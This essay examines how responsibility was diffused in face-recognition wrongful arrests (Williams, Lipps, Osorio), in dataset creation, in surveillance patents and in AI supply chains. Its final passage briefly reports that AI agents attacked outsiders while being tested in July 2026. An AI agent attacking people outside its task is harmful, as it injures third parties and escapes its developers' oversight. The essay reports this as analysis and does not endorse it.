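In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop he had last visited in 2014. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest. Williams sued, and the city later settled without admitting liability. The documents and testimony his lawyers obtained show how one photograph got from the shop to the judge. Most of the details below come from his side of the case, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

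### From the shop's camera to a warrant

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He stayed for two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras, which filmed him from above and never recorded his face clearly. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

Detroit police did not act on the case for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the footage to the department's crime intelligence unit, where an analyst forwarded it to the Michigan State Police for a search. The department had no face recognition policy at the time, and nobody rejected the image for poor quality.

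The state police used software from DataWorks Plus, a reseller. Quartz reported that the matching algorithms came from the Japanese company NEC and Rank One Computing in Colorado. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, DataWorks judged an algorithm by searching with low-quality pictures of people it knew were in the database, and did not formally measure accuracy or bias. Like MegaFace's main test, these tests did not include searches for people who were not in the database.

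According to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested*, the search would have produced a row of candidates from each algorithm, with confidence scores. Williams's driving licence photograph was among them. The state police sent Detroit a report that named only Williams and gave no score. It had a prominent warning that the result was an "investigative lead only" and not *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds that US police need for an arrest.

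The photograph came from an expired licence. The state also held Williams's newer licence photograph, which the software had not returned as a likely match. This was a reason to doubt the match. If Williams had been the man in the cap, the newer picture should probably have scored well too, though pose or lighting can make one picture of a person score lower than another.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May, tried to arrange a photo line-up for people who had been in the shop, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. In July Bussa instead showed six photographs to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. She compared the photographs with a video still she had brought along and picked Williams.

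Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition had come back "with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. He did not mention that she had never seen the thief or that the still was blurred. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request, and then the county prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved it too. Bussa did not give the video to the prosecutor or the magistrate.

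In September 2019 Detroit banned the use of face recognition for non-violent thefts, but nobody withdrew the warrant. More than three months later, officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, so he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest but kept the right to bring it again.

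Almost everyone involved could have made a check that the others were less able to make:

| Party | What it had | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| DataWorks, NEC and Rank One | The software and test photographs | How often a search names someone when the culprit is not in the gallery |
| Detroit's first detective and analyst | The still and the footage | Whether enough of the face was visible for a search |
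| State police examiner | All the candidates and their scores | Why Williams's newer photograph did not match |
| Bussa | The case file | Where Williams was that day, and whether a car linked to the suspected thief was his |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | Bussa's written request | Whether the witness had been in the shop |

The state police examiner knew the most about the match but had no say over the arrest. Bussa then summarized a page that carried a warning in capital letters with the word "hit", leaving out the warning. The magistrate could have stopped the arrest by asking one question, but knew less about the match than anyone who had handled it earlier.

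James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". This is partly fair, because Bussa was in the best position to check the match. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft. Bussa also obtained the warrant for Michael Oliver, another Detroit man whom face recognition had wrongly matched, according to Oliver's *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021). But Williams's lawyers say that the department had never trained Bussa in face recognition or detective work. In April 2019 the department had introduced checks on photograph quality and a second examiner for every match, but it did not apply them to earlier searches or require detectives outside the intelligence unit to know about them.

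### Why a line-up cannot confirm a look-alike

The rule that a match is only a lead protects people if the evidence police gather afterwards is independent of the match, but a line-up usually isn't. A search returns the closest faces in the gallery, so even an innocent man it picks out looks unusually like the person in the police image, and a witness who sees him next to five ordinary strangers may well choose him. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup".

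A line-up can add little evidence when software chose the suspect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him through a car's number plate, but 50% of the time if software chose him for his appearance. The strength of the evidence is the chance of picking a guilty suspect divided by the chance of picking an innocent one, which is 60/10, or 6, in the first case and 60/50, or 1.2, in the second.

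The value of the line-up also depends on how good the lead was. Craig once said that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. This was a guess, but if it were accurate, the odds that a lead is right would be 1 to 24. An identification with a strength of 6 would then raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 4% to 20%, while one with a strength of 1.2 would raise it only to about 5%.

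The line-up in Williams's case was weaker still, because the contractor had no memory of the thief. She compared a still from the video with a licence photograph, as the software had done, and Bussa then presented the two results as separate evidence. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes each wrongful arrest in Detroit that resulted from the technology to a line-up built on a face match. Phone records, fingerprints or an alibi would be better tests of a lead because they do not depend on what the suspect looks like.

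### What Detroit agreed to change

In June 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the new police rules:

- Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so a shoplifting case would not qualify.
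- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the lead. The report must show the original picture, list its defects, and give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database.
- Police may hold a line-up only if other reliable evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.
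- A face match and a line-up identification together are not enough for a warrant. Two commanding officers must approve the request, and the prosecutor must receive the face recognition report if police bring charges.

The department also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face matches between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

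The settlement's terms moved responsibility, mostly within the police department. A detective can no longer take a match to a prosecutor with a signature from the timekeeping office, and officers who break the face recognition rules face dismissal. The requirement to count a person's other photographs addresses the problem of the expired licence. The settlement is also close to Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance, because a judge can enforce the rules and the department must show the ACLU any proposed changes.

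The most important of the new rules is probably the one about warrants, because it makes someone look for evidence other than a facial resemblance. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs. But three people can agree that two faces look alike and still be wrong about who committed the crime.

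The agreement covers less of what happened before the detective received the match. Williams had sued the city, its police chief and Bussa. The state police, who ran the search, and the companies that supplied the software were not parties to the agreement and took on no duties under it. Detroit's examiners do not have to disclose the similarity score, although Williams had complained about the lack of one. The agreement does not bind other police forces.

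### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. In July, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She said she had never been to North Dakota.

Police in West Fargo, a separate city from Fargo, ran the search that produced Lipps's name. They were investigating a similar fraud and searched for a match to the photograph on a fake card, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The software was very probably Clearview AI's. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that West Fargo uses Clearview, and Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* records a $1,000 payment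 to the company in 2020. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the match was to a picture of her on social media, where Clearview gets many of its faces.

Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out in March 2026 that the person pictured on a fake card might not be the person using it. The software could therefore have matched the photograph correctly, for example if a forger had copied Lipps's picture from the internet. West Fargo's chief said only that the search had found someone with "similar features". If the card did show Lipps, a more accurate algorithm would have matched her with even greater confidence, and NIST's tests could not have revealed the problem.

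The two departments describe the next step differently. Zibolski said that West Fargo had forwarded the result and that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that it had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures. West Fargo told MPR News that it had shared the information at Fargo's request and had never had enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in its own city. Fargo therefore acted on the match without knowing which picture it came from, while West Fargo, which knew how weak the match was, did not act on it.

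Fargo's leaders seem to have known even less. The department first said its detectives had used a tool from the state's intelligence centre, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Zibolski later said neither he nor his senior staff had known that West Fargo had a face recognition system, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

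After receiving the name, Fargo detective Lucas Heck compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures. This brought in a new image, but it was still a judgement about appearance. Lipps's lawyers say her build, facial features and tattoos did not match those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). They also accuse Heck of not disclosing that the match came from the card, as TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports.

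Lipps spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, and then could not pay the $100,000 bail in North Dakota. She entered the county jail in Fargo on 30 October, according to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). The department says it learned of this on 5 December, and officers interviewed her two weeks later. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the frauds, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, having lost her home and her car.

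Each agency described its role in a way that left the decisive check to someone else. West Fargo had not charged anyone. Zibolski argued that the state's attorney had reviewed the investigation, and that a judge had found probable cause and authorised her transfer from Tennessee. This is a weak defence, because the prosecutor and the judge relied on what the police told them. Nobody appears to have asked for the bank records before the arrest, though those records settled the matter within days once her lawyer raised them.

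Zibolski then admitted errors, required a commander to approve each face search, and barred his officers from using other local departments' systems because "we don't know how it's run". He apologised for any loss of public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the first investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might refile the charges.

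In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case permanently. FindLaw expects the number of authorities involved to make it harder to determine who is liable, an example of the problem of many hands.

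### A ruling in Kentucky

A court has addressed a detective's duty more clearly in a simpler case. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

On 6 November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects US officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The judge decided it does not protect Kilmer at this stage, because he saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant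 if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling is preliminary, so the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's account is true, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling. Its reasoning would still apply to Bussa's conduct in Detroit, because the court treated what a detective leaves out of a warrant request as part of the wrong. Osorio's complaint says that Florence's police already had a policy of using matches only as leads. Such a policy did not prevent his arrest, but it makes it harder for a detective to claim he was never told that a match was not enough.

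### Matches from outside the police, and matches against an alibi

Jason Killinger, a truck driver, sued after his arrest in Reno, Nevada. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, presents the case as a test of police reliance on private security systems. With such systems, a business rather than the police decides who goes into the gallery and how close a match must be. Rules like Detroit's would not control how that match was made, because they govern searches that police request or run.

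Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. They arrested a man named Dillon, who told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), the facial recognition match was the key evidence police used to challenge this alibi. They should have used the alibi to test the match instead. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, criticises police there for treating candidate matches as probable cause. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 the ACLU sued the city's police department and others on his behalf.

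### How many cases there are, and what police gain

CBS News counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated* (Sanford, 2024) reported that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, knew of at least seven misidentifications as of February 2024. Six of the people misidentified were Black. Seven cases are too few to tell how much of this pattern is due to the software's error rates and how much to whom police search for and whose photos are in their galleries.

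These counts are a minimum, since people may never learn of a false match. Williams found out because a detective showed him the lead report during an interview. An ACLU (2024) brief in another Detroit case cites reporting that police seldom disclose their use of the technology. The counts also leave out any innocent person who pleaded guilty without learning about the search. Detroit's audit could reveal cases that no journalist or lawyer has found, but most police forces aren't required to do one.

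Police have a serious argument for keeping the technology. A detective who has a video of a suspect but no name may have no other way to start, as in the Indiana shooting that state police solved with Clearview. Witnesses and informants also lead police to innocent people, so banning face searches would not eliminate wrongful arrests. Even after the Lipps case, Fargo kept using the state's system. Zibolski said that the department had learned of other people by sending surveillance pictures to that system, and that police had arrested someone else over the frauds.

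There is little basis for weighing these benefits against the known errors. Detroit's police must tell their civilian board each week how many searches they ran, how many leads those searches produced and how many searches produced none. But those figures count a lead as a success even if it names the wrong person, as the one about Williams did. It would be useful to follow each lead to the end of the case and record whether it named the culprit or someone else, and how long it took to clear anyone wrongly named. Police departments have the files needed for this, but vendors and NIST do not.

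### What the suppliers left to the police

In its bid for Detroit's contract, DataWorks wrote that pictures without enough correction for angle and lighting might be "unsearchable". Its software nevertheless returned candidates for a blurred image of a man in a cap. A supplier can make its program reject such a picture, or require an examiner to record a reason for searching with it. Either change would protect people in every city that buys the product, whereas a warning printed on the results protects them only if the detective who reads it heeds it.

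After Williams's arrest became public, Rank One said it would act against police misuse of its technology, according to ITPro's *Rank One Computing to address misuse of its facial recognition technology*. Rank One was treating the arrest as a customer's mistake, which it largely was. But Williams's lawyers point out that in NIST's demographic study, both of Rank One's algorithms falsely matched Black people far more often than white people. NEC had not submitted any algorithms for that part of the test. Both companies could have learned about such errors before detectives saw any results.

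The lawsuits put little pressure on the software vendors. Williams and Lipps sued cities and police officers, and Osorio sued a detective, but none of them sued the company whose software made the match. One reason is that Williams based his claim on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government, so a suit over an unlawful arrest naturally targets the police. A city that loses such a case has reason to retrain its detectives, but the vendor can keep selling the same software to other departments.

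## What the face recognition cases share and where they differ

Almost every party in the face recognition cases could name someone better placed to prevent harm, and some of them were right. They differed in how much they controlled and how much they could have found out:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could know | What it said about harm | Whom it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department (FERET) | Purpose and funding | That police would use the results | Nothing; police use was the aim | Nobody |
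| NIST | Test faces and error measures | Error rates for each group | By 2019, that a false match could lead to detention | The buyer |
| University of Washington (MegaFace) | Access to the photographs | Who had asked for them | Nothing about misuse in its papers | Researchers who accepted its terms |
| Duke (DukeMTMC) | Filming and release | By 2018, which companies used the videos | In 2019, that it had broken its own protocol | Users, through a licence |
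| Microsoft (MS-Celeb-1M) | Photographs, names and terms | That companies used them | Nothing; it said the challenge was over | Users, through research-only terms |
| Google (FaceNet) | Publication and its own products | That people could misuse face search | A warning from its chairman, none in the paper | Nobody |
| OpenFace team | Code and licence | That others built surveillance tools with it | A request to respect privacy | Users |
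| Clearview AI | Gallery, algorithm and accounts | Individual searches | That it had a right to public information | Police officers |
| Amazon (Rekognition) | Default threshold and servers | That police ignored its advice | That police should use a 99% threshold | Police and Congress |
| Wiley (Uyghur paper) | Publication and retraction | By 2019, that Chinese police sorted people by ethnicity | That the paper concerned a technology, not a use | The authors' university |
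| Software vendors (arrests) | Limits on picture quality | That poor pictures give poor matches | That a match is only a lead | Police |
| Detectives (arrests) | The investigation | Alibis and the source of the match | Little; some left out the warning | Prosecutors and judges |

NIST and the OpenFace team could see the general danger but had no control over any particular search. Clearview and Amazon ran the searches on their own servers, so they had the knowledge and the means to act. The detectives did too, since they could have checked where a suspect had been. The two companies and the detectives therefore deserve more blame than NIST or the OpenFace team, although all of them left some responsibility to others. Duke's Carlo Tomasi was unusual in saying plainly that he was at fault.

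### Five forms of deferral

Under a research-only licence, the people who download the data decide whether to follow the terms, and they have the most to gain from ignoring them. Duke's licence did not exclude police forces or armies. The University of Washington could have made its terms meaningful by questioning applicants, but it approved one request in under a minute.

Disclaimers are easy to write, and the OpenFace team's request, the late note on Labeled Faces in the Wild and the Michigan State Police's warning in capital letters were all sensible. A warning can inform someone who is undecided, but it has little effect on someone who already wants to go ahead. The detective in Robert Williams's case left the state police's warning out of his summary.

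Buyers and vendors who treat an accuracy score as proof that a system is fit for use defer in the other direction, to a tester earlier in the chain who may never have agreed to judge fitness. A score measures how an algorithm performed on certain photographs, while fitness also depends on the gallery, the threshold, and whether police should run the search at all.

An exemption for public data leaves nobody responsible for considering the people in the data. Once the review board in Wilmington decided that YouTube videos were public, no one else had the job of considering the 38 people in them. The MegaFace team relied on Creative Commons licences in much the same way, and Clearview based a constitutional argument on its photos being public.

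The human check at the end is the most reasonable of these arrangements in principle, because a detective, unlike a programmer, can find an alibi. It fails if the reviewer only repeats the software's judgement that two faces look alike. Nguyen and colleagues include shifting responsibility to end users in their nine categories of conditions under which, they argue, accountability cannot be achieved. Their argument is too pessimistic about the arrests, since Williams and Angela Lipps could each name the detective who had failed to check.

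These forms of deferral can also combine, so that each party relies on a check the other has not made. A vendor sells its software on the understanding that officers will check the matches, and an officer trusts a match because the vendor's algorithm scored well.

### How consent declined over four periods

Raji and Fried divide the history of face datasets into four periods, separated by FERET in 1996, Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 and Facebook's DeepFace in 2014. Their counts for the periods add up to 120 datasets, fewer than the 133 in the whole survey:

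| Period | Datasets | Average number of images | Largest dataset (images) | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 14,126 | Photo sessions |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 121,589 | Photo sessions, government records |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 750,000 | The web, surveillance cameras |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 50 million | Mostly the web |

One collection of 50 million celebrity photographs accounts for about two-fifths of the images in the last period, so the size of a typical dataset grew less than the average size did.

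In the first two periods, papers often recorded that the people in the photographs had agreed to take part. The organisers of the first vendor test, in 2000, wrote that they had told their unpaid volunteers the purpose of the test and obtained their consent. The pictures were also harder to copy, because some groups had to send them on hard drives. Once dataset builders began collecting pictures from the web, they could no longer ask everyone. To add children to Labeled Faces in the Wild, one team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "kid". Such projects rarely sought even the parents' consent.

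Raji and Fried describe this decline in consent without counting how many datasets had it in each period. The decline was not uniform, since NIST was already using visa applicants' photographs by the early 2000s. But the timing suggests that cost mattered more than any change in researchers' scruples. Neural networks performed better with larger datasets, and web pictures cost far less than paid models and photographers.

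Consent also protects only the people in the photographs. Restoring it would leave the problem of wrongful arrests where it was.

### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Datasets show what researchers worked with, but not who used the results. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues followed computer vision papers to the patents that cite them. They collected more than 19,000 CVPR conference papers from 1990 to 2020 and linked them to more than 23,000 patents. Manual checks showed that over 99% of the links were correct, though the method missed 22% of existing links.

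Six researchers read a sample of 100 papers from 2010 to 2020 and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology handled. According to *Nature*'s press release, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents, the data concerned whole bodies or body parts, such as faces. Most of the others that handled human data dealt with places like homes, offices and streets. Only one paper and one patent were solely about non-human subjects, and the rest did not specify.

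The team then made a list of words that indicated human data and had a program search every patent for them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these words. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

That is an increase from about 330 papers to about 1,840, with eight conference years counted in each decade. Most of it comes from general growth, because the number of papers cited in patents grew by a factor of 3.5, while the surveillance share grew by a factor of about 1.6.

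Kalluri and colleagues found the pattern in most institutions, countries and subfields with at least ten papers cited in patents. At 74% of these institutions, in 83% of the countries and in 69% of the subfields, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents.

For these figures, Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance very broadly, as any gathering of data that can be connected to other people, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could qualify. They tested each word on ten patents and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory rather than a shop. But even a word that was right in all ten patents could be misleading in up to a quarter of the others, at 95% confidence.

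A single surveillance patent is also enough for a paper to count. Suppose half of all patents contain one of the words by chance. A paper with one patent would then have a 50% chance of counting, and a paper with three would have an 88% chance. If later papers had more patents each, that alone could explain part of the rise, though papers from the 1990s have had longer to accumulate them.

A patent citation doesn't show that a paper's methods were deployed. Inventors cite papers as background or to show how their own idea differs, and many patents never become products. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the narrower category of algorithms, such as face recognition, that someone could use to monitor individuals or groups. It notes that any one topic of concern may account for a small part of the field's output. Studies of publications can also understate the problem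 because, as CSET points out, they omit classified research and unpublished industry work.

The study is therefore good evidence that analysing people is a normal part of computer vision, but only weak evidence of how much surveillance resulted. It also makes it harder for some researchers to claim that they did not foresee how their work would be used. A patent written years after a paper cannot show what the paper's authors expected. The papers read by hand are better evidence of this, because in most of them the authors described or demonstrated the analysis of people.

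Many of these authors called people "objects". One paper explicitly used the word for both things and human body parts. Another did not mention people in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure included "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of Kalluri's co-authors, says in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

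"Object" is also the ordinary technical term for anything a detector can find, and one program may find dogs, cars and pedestrians. Using the word therefore does not prove that anyone meant to hide surveillance. Still, an ethics reviewer who reads only the text of such a paper could easily miss that it is about people.

### How modular work narrows responsibility

Engineers build large systems from modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This is sensible because nobody can keep track of every detail. Widder and Nafus found that the AI engineers they interviewed divided responsibility for harm the same way. Most acknowledged that harm could happen but saw dealing with it as someone else's job, usually outside their team.

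They reasoned this way at every stage. One engineer far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demonstration, expected the next engineer to know about its possible biases and the client to bear the final responsibility. Further downstream, a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with those customers for him. He was close to the users and chose to stay away from them, so distance from the user cannot be the whole explanation.

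The engineers paid more attention to problems contained within one part of a system. A military AI researcher worried about mathematical bias in weapons but less about whom his customers would aim them at. Similarly, face recognition companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within months but took much longer to question sales to the police.

Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024) give an older example of the danger in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*. An engineer wrote a program that correctly moved an X-ray device to different heights above a table. A technician later set the device to table-top height, and it crushed a patient. Robinson and colleagues want everyone involved in software, including users, to share responsibility. This might encourage engineers to ask what will be on the table, but it carries the same risk of diffusion as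 the Princeton plan for sharing the care of datasets.

Some of the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study did act on harms outside their module. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a face recognition system. Anyone could still train one, but it took more work.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. People are also poor judges of why they failed to act. But *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports a similar result from other interviews, in which developers committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility to users.

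### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extend the argument from teams to separate companies. A company can often see only one or two steps along its supply chain, and they call the point where its view ends the *accountability horizon*. The provider of a model knows how it trained the model but not every setting in which customers will use it, while customers know their own setting but not how the provider trained the model. In many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk reliably.

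*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may keep a known risk confidential, and that some risks arise only when several suppliers' choices combine. The probability of a false match, for example, depends on both the vendor's error rate and the size of the police gallery.

When Duke's researchers released their videos, they could not see who would go on to use them. But suppliers can often find out who their users are if they try. The University of Washington had a list of everyone who requested MegaFace, and the companies that used Duke's videos published papers under their own names. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services typically make few checks on customers' identities or intentions, and suggest "know your customer" rules like those in finance.

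Outsiders can also trace some links. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that develop, finance or use AI. A map made this way omits private deals, so it would probably have missed Clearview while police officers were quietly sharing its free trials with one another.

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while disclaiming liability. Raji and Fried argue nearly the opposite, that selling face recognition over the internet instead of as a software package took control away from developers. Both are partly right, because a developer loses sight of what its customers build but can change a setting or close an account at any time, which it could not do with software it had already handed over. Amazon could have enforced its threshold, and Clearview noticed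 when officers searched for a reporter. This remaining control matters more for judging blame than the lost visibility does.

A legal review of the paper on Jotwell concludes that often no single entity can be held accountable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) likewise describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. But several parties can still each be responsible. When the EU imposed sanctions over Moscow's cameras, it listed the police, the city's technology department and two vendors, each for its own part.

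### Diffusion and its rivals

At least three other explanations could account for the same inaction. A party may not have foreseen the harm. It may have foreseen the harm but found it too burdensome to prevent. Or it may have wanted the surveillance and not considered it a harm.

These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who lacked foresight should change course on learning of the harm, while someone who follows incentives should change only when carrying on becomes less rewarding. Someone who supports surveillance will openly name police use as an application and see no reason to stop. Diffusion of responsibility predicts that a party would have acted if it had known no one else would.

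Open endorsement of surveillance best explains the government's role. The Defense Department funded FERET because it wanted a tool for police and intelligence agencies. Endorsement also explains much of MegaFace and DukeMTMC, whose creators cited police searches and an airport arrest as examples of useful applications. Lack of foresight can excuse them for not predicting particular users at first, but not for continuing to distribute the data once surveillance companies were openly using it. Microsoft's team did not promote surveillance in the same way. It wanted to give researchers data comparable to Google's private collection, so professional rewards and limited foresight are more likely explanations.

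Diffusion of responsibility fits the published algorithms better than it fits Clearview or Amazon. Hill's interviewees assumed that someone later in the chain would deal with the consequences, and the OpenFace team left the consequences to its users. But incentives would predict the same conduct, because researchers gain credit for publishing and none for holding back. Diffusion is not needed to explain Clearview, which controlled nearly everything and whose founders had offered the software for political screening. Amazon knew that police ignored its advice and could have made them follow it, so commercial motives are more plausible than confusion about who was responsible.

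Different explanations apply to different parties in the ethnicity papers. The papers listed public security as a use, and the government that funded them ran the police. Wiley, however, relied on a Chinese university's approval, and computing researchers often treat an exemption from ethics review as approval. Both Wiley and these researchers accepted that someone else had done the checking.

The arrest of Angela Lipps comes closest to the bystander experiment. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo's police had searched the banks' surveillance pictures, when they had searched only the photograph on a fake card. If the detectives had known this, they would have had a clear reason to run the search themselves. The detective in Williams's case is harder to excuse this way, because he knew that his witness had only watched the video, and he did not tell the prosecutor.

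Internal messages from before each decision would be the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. They would show whether a party had discussed the harm, what it thought others were doing, and what it expected to lose by preventing it. A university may have to release such records on request, as the University of Washington did with its download list, but companies usually disclose them only in lawsuits.

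The three companies named in Gender Shades soon cut their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the paper did not name, still did badly, although it had access to the same findings. If a lack of information had been the only problem, publication should have helped Amazon as well. The difference suggests that public embarrassment mattered, although nobody knows how Amazon would have scored before the paper came out.

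Talk of "diffusion" can also become an excuse, as Robinson and colleagues note that people use the problem of many hands to deflect responsibility. The word "diffusion" makes a decision sound like something that happened to a group, which is misleading when a company knew of a danger and had the power to reduce it. Thompson's criteria avoid this by basing each party's responsibility on what it contributed and whether its ignorance was negligent, however many others were involved.

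### What changed conduct

Outside pressure worked best on parties that still controlled the harmful step and stood to lose something by continuing. Press reports embarrassed Duke and Microsoft into closing the official download sites for the datasets they had created, but the two no longer controlled the data. Researchers went on using copies in an estimated 640 papers the following year.

Audits improved the products they tested but did not stop police from buying them. The large companies restricted police sales only during the protests of 2020, and specialist vendors with less to lose kept selling.

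Lawsuits had more lasting effects when they changed what a party was allowed to do. Williams's settlement, which a court can enforce, stopped Detroit police from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. The ACLU's settlement ended most of Clearview's sales to private businesses. The class action for money did not change Clearview's practices, and it gave the people in Clearview's database a financial interest in the company's growth.

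Foreign penalties had less effect. Clearview had paid none of its European fines by September 2023. NtechLab kept expanding in Russia after the EU sanctioned it, because the Russian state was its customer and protector.

Raji and Fried note that several US cities have forbidden government use of face recognition. Such a ban can prevent searches by the city's own departments, but unless it also covers results from other agencies, it may not stop a detective from acting on an outside match, as one in Fargo did. A new rule also doesn't undo earlier searches unless someone reviews them. Detroit restricted face recognition in 2019, but Williams was still arrested afterward because of an earlier search.

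## Frontier models: who was responsible for the agent incidents of July 2026

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As with face recognition software, many organisations are involved in its development and use, but one company usually carries out several of the stages that universities, vendors and police forces had divided among them. In two incidents in July 2026, *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked outsiders while their developer or a government institute was testing them, before any customer was involved.

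### The parties to a frontier model

| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers, such as websites and paid annotators | Whether to provide data, and on what terms | What a model learned from their work |
| The developer's training teams | Data, practice tasks and rewards | What users will later ask for |
| The developer's safety teams | Tests, filters and advice on release | Flaws in practice tasks that nobody has checked |
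| The developer's product teams | Accounts, default settings and terms of use | What a customer's software does with the output |
| Cloud hosts | The computers | What their customers' models are doing |
| Outside evaluators | The design of their own tests | How the developer trained the model |
| Companies that adapt or embed the model | The instructions, data and tools they give it | How the developer trained the model |
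| Users | What they ask for, and whether to act on the result | Most of the earlier decisions |

Three of these parties work for the same developer. Duke's researchers could not know who would train software on their videos, but the head of an AI company can ask the training team what it did. Such a company still has the problem of many hands, but someone there has the authority to appoint an overseer.

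A developer that runs its model on servers it owns or rents can also record what customers do, block requests and close accounts. Clearview and Amazon had the same kind of control. A developer gives up this control by releasing an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model, just as the OpenFace team could not recall its code.

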